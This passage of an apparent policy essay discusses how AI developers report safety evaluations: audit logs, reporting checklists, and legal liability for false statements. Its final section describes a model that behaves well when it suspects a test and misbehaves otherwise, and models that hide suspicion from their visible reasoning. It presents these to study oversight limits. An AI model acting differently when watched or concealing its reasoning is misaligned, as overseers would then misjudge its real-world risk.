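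**Access to logs.** A log is an automatic record of a test, including the instructions to the model, its answers and the number of attempts. An auditor with the logs could discover that a company ran a test five times and reported the lowest score, or spent one afternoon on elicitation rather than three weeks. An auditor couldn't confirm either from a written report. The logs would have to cover all of the company's tests, since a company that chooses which logs to hand over can leave out the tests it left out of the report. Logs may also contain trade secrets and dangerous information, so auditors would need secure access.

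### What a simple checklist can still do

A bare checklist can still be useful, and it is a good place to start because it takes little work. A company that has run a test properly already knows who graded it and how many questions it had, and can cover many of the items in STREAM in a few sentences. Even a small improvement in reporting could justify an hour's work on a model that millions of people will use.

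A checklist can also help establish what a normal report contains. The CONSORT flow diagram, for instance, has become normal in obstetrics and gynaecology even in journals that don't require it. No one can say how much of that is due to the guideline, but a shared list at least gives authors and readers the same expectations. Currently, a developer that omits human scores can point to competitors that omit them too.

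New developers would probably gain the most from mandatory safety reporting. Leading companies already have safety teams that know what to report, while a smaller company may be writing its first model report. The trial in which students wrote fuller methods sections with CONSORT prompts supports this, though companies may have reasons to hide information that the students did not.

Written answers also create a record that someone can check years later. Under the US law on trial results, for example, sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries in the register, so a trial that looks overdue because its sponsor entered the wrong date still counts as a breach. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could make a false checklist answer a breach too. If a company writes that it tested a model without its safeguards and an employee later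 reveals that it didn't, investigators have much more to act on than if the company had written nothing.

Lawmakers might mistake a completed form for proof that a model is safe, and see no need to pay for anyone to check it. Nobody has measured how often this happens. But Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring clinical trial results to be reported, and almost two decades later the FDA was still sending reminders to comply.

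### What complete reporting cannot repair

A company can describe a test fully and still have measured the wrong thing. For example, it might test a model's hacking ability with puzzles that an expert could solve in an hour, when the danger is an attack that takes several days. A full report would let an informed reader notice the mismatch, but it would not show how the model performs on the longer task. A regulator needs the power to demand a better test, or the staff to run one, to find that out. Reporting rules are even less useful against dangers that no one has yet designed a test for.

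A more awkward problem arises if the model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a possible test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 96% of test cases this way, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them (4% × 10%). If it rarely classifies ordinary use this way, its misbehavior rate there will be close to 10%, about 25 times as high. The company could report the 0.4% with its sample size, confidence interval and every other item on the list, and readers would still underestimate how often the model misbehaves in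 ordinary use.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can generate reasoning about whether it is in a test and then act as it would otherwise. Developers should still report how often such reasoning appears, because readers need that number to judge how far to trust the result.

Auditors may not be able to settle the question from logs either, because a model may recognise a test without leaving any trace of suspicion in them. The institute also reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. *Loss of Oversight*, another of the institute's reports, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and examines how AI systems could become harder to audit and investigate.

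Readers can't fix the problem by looking only at the cases where the model showed no suspicion, because there may be too few. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of 500 cases, only 20 would remain. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).
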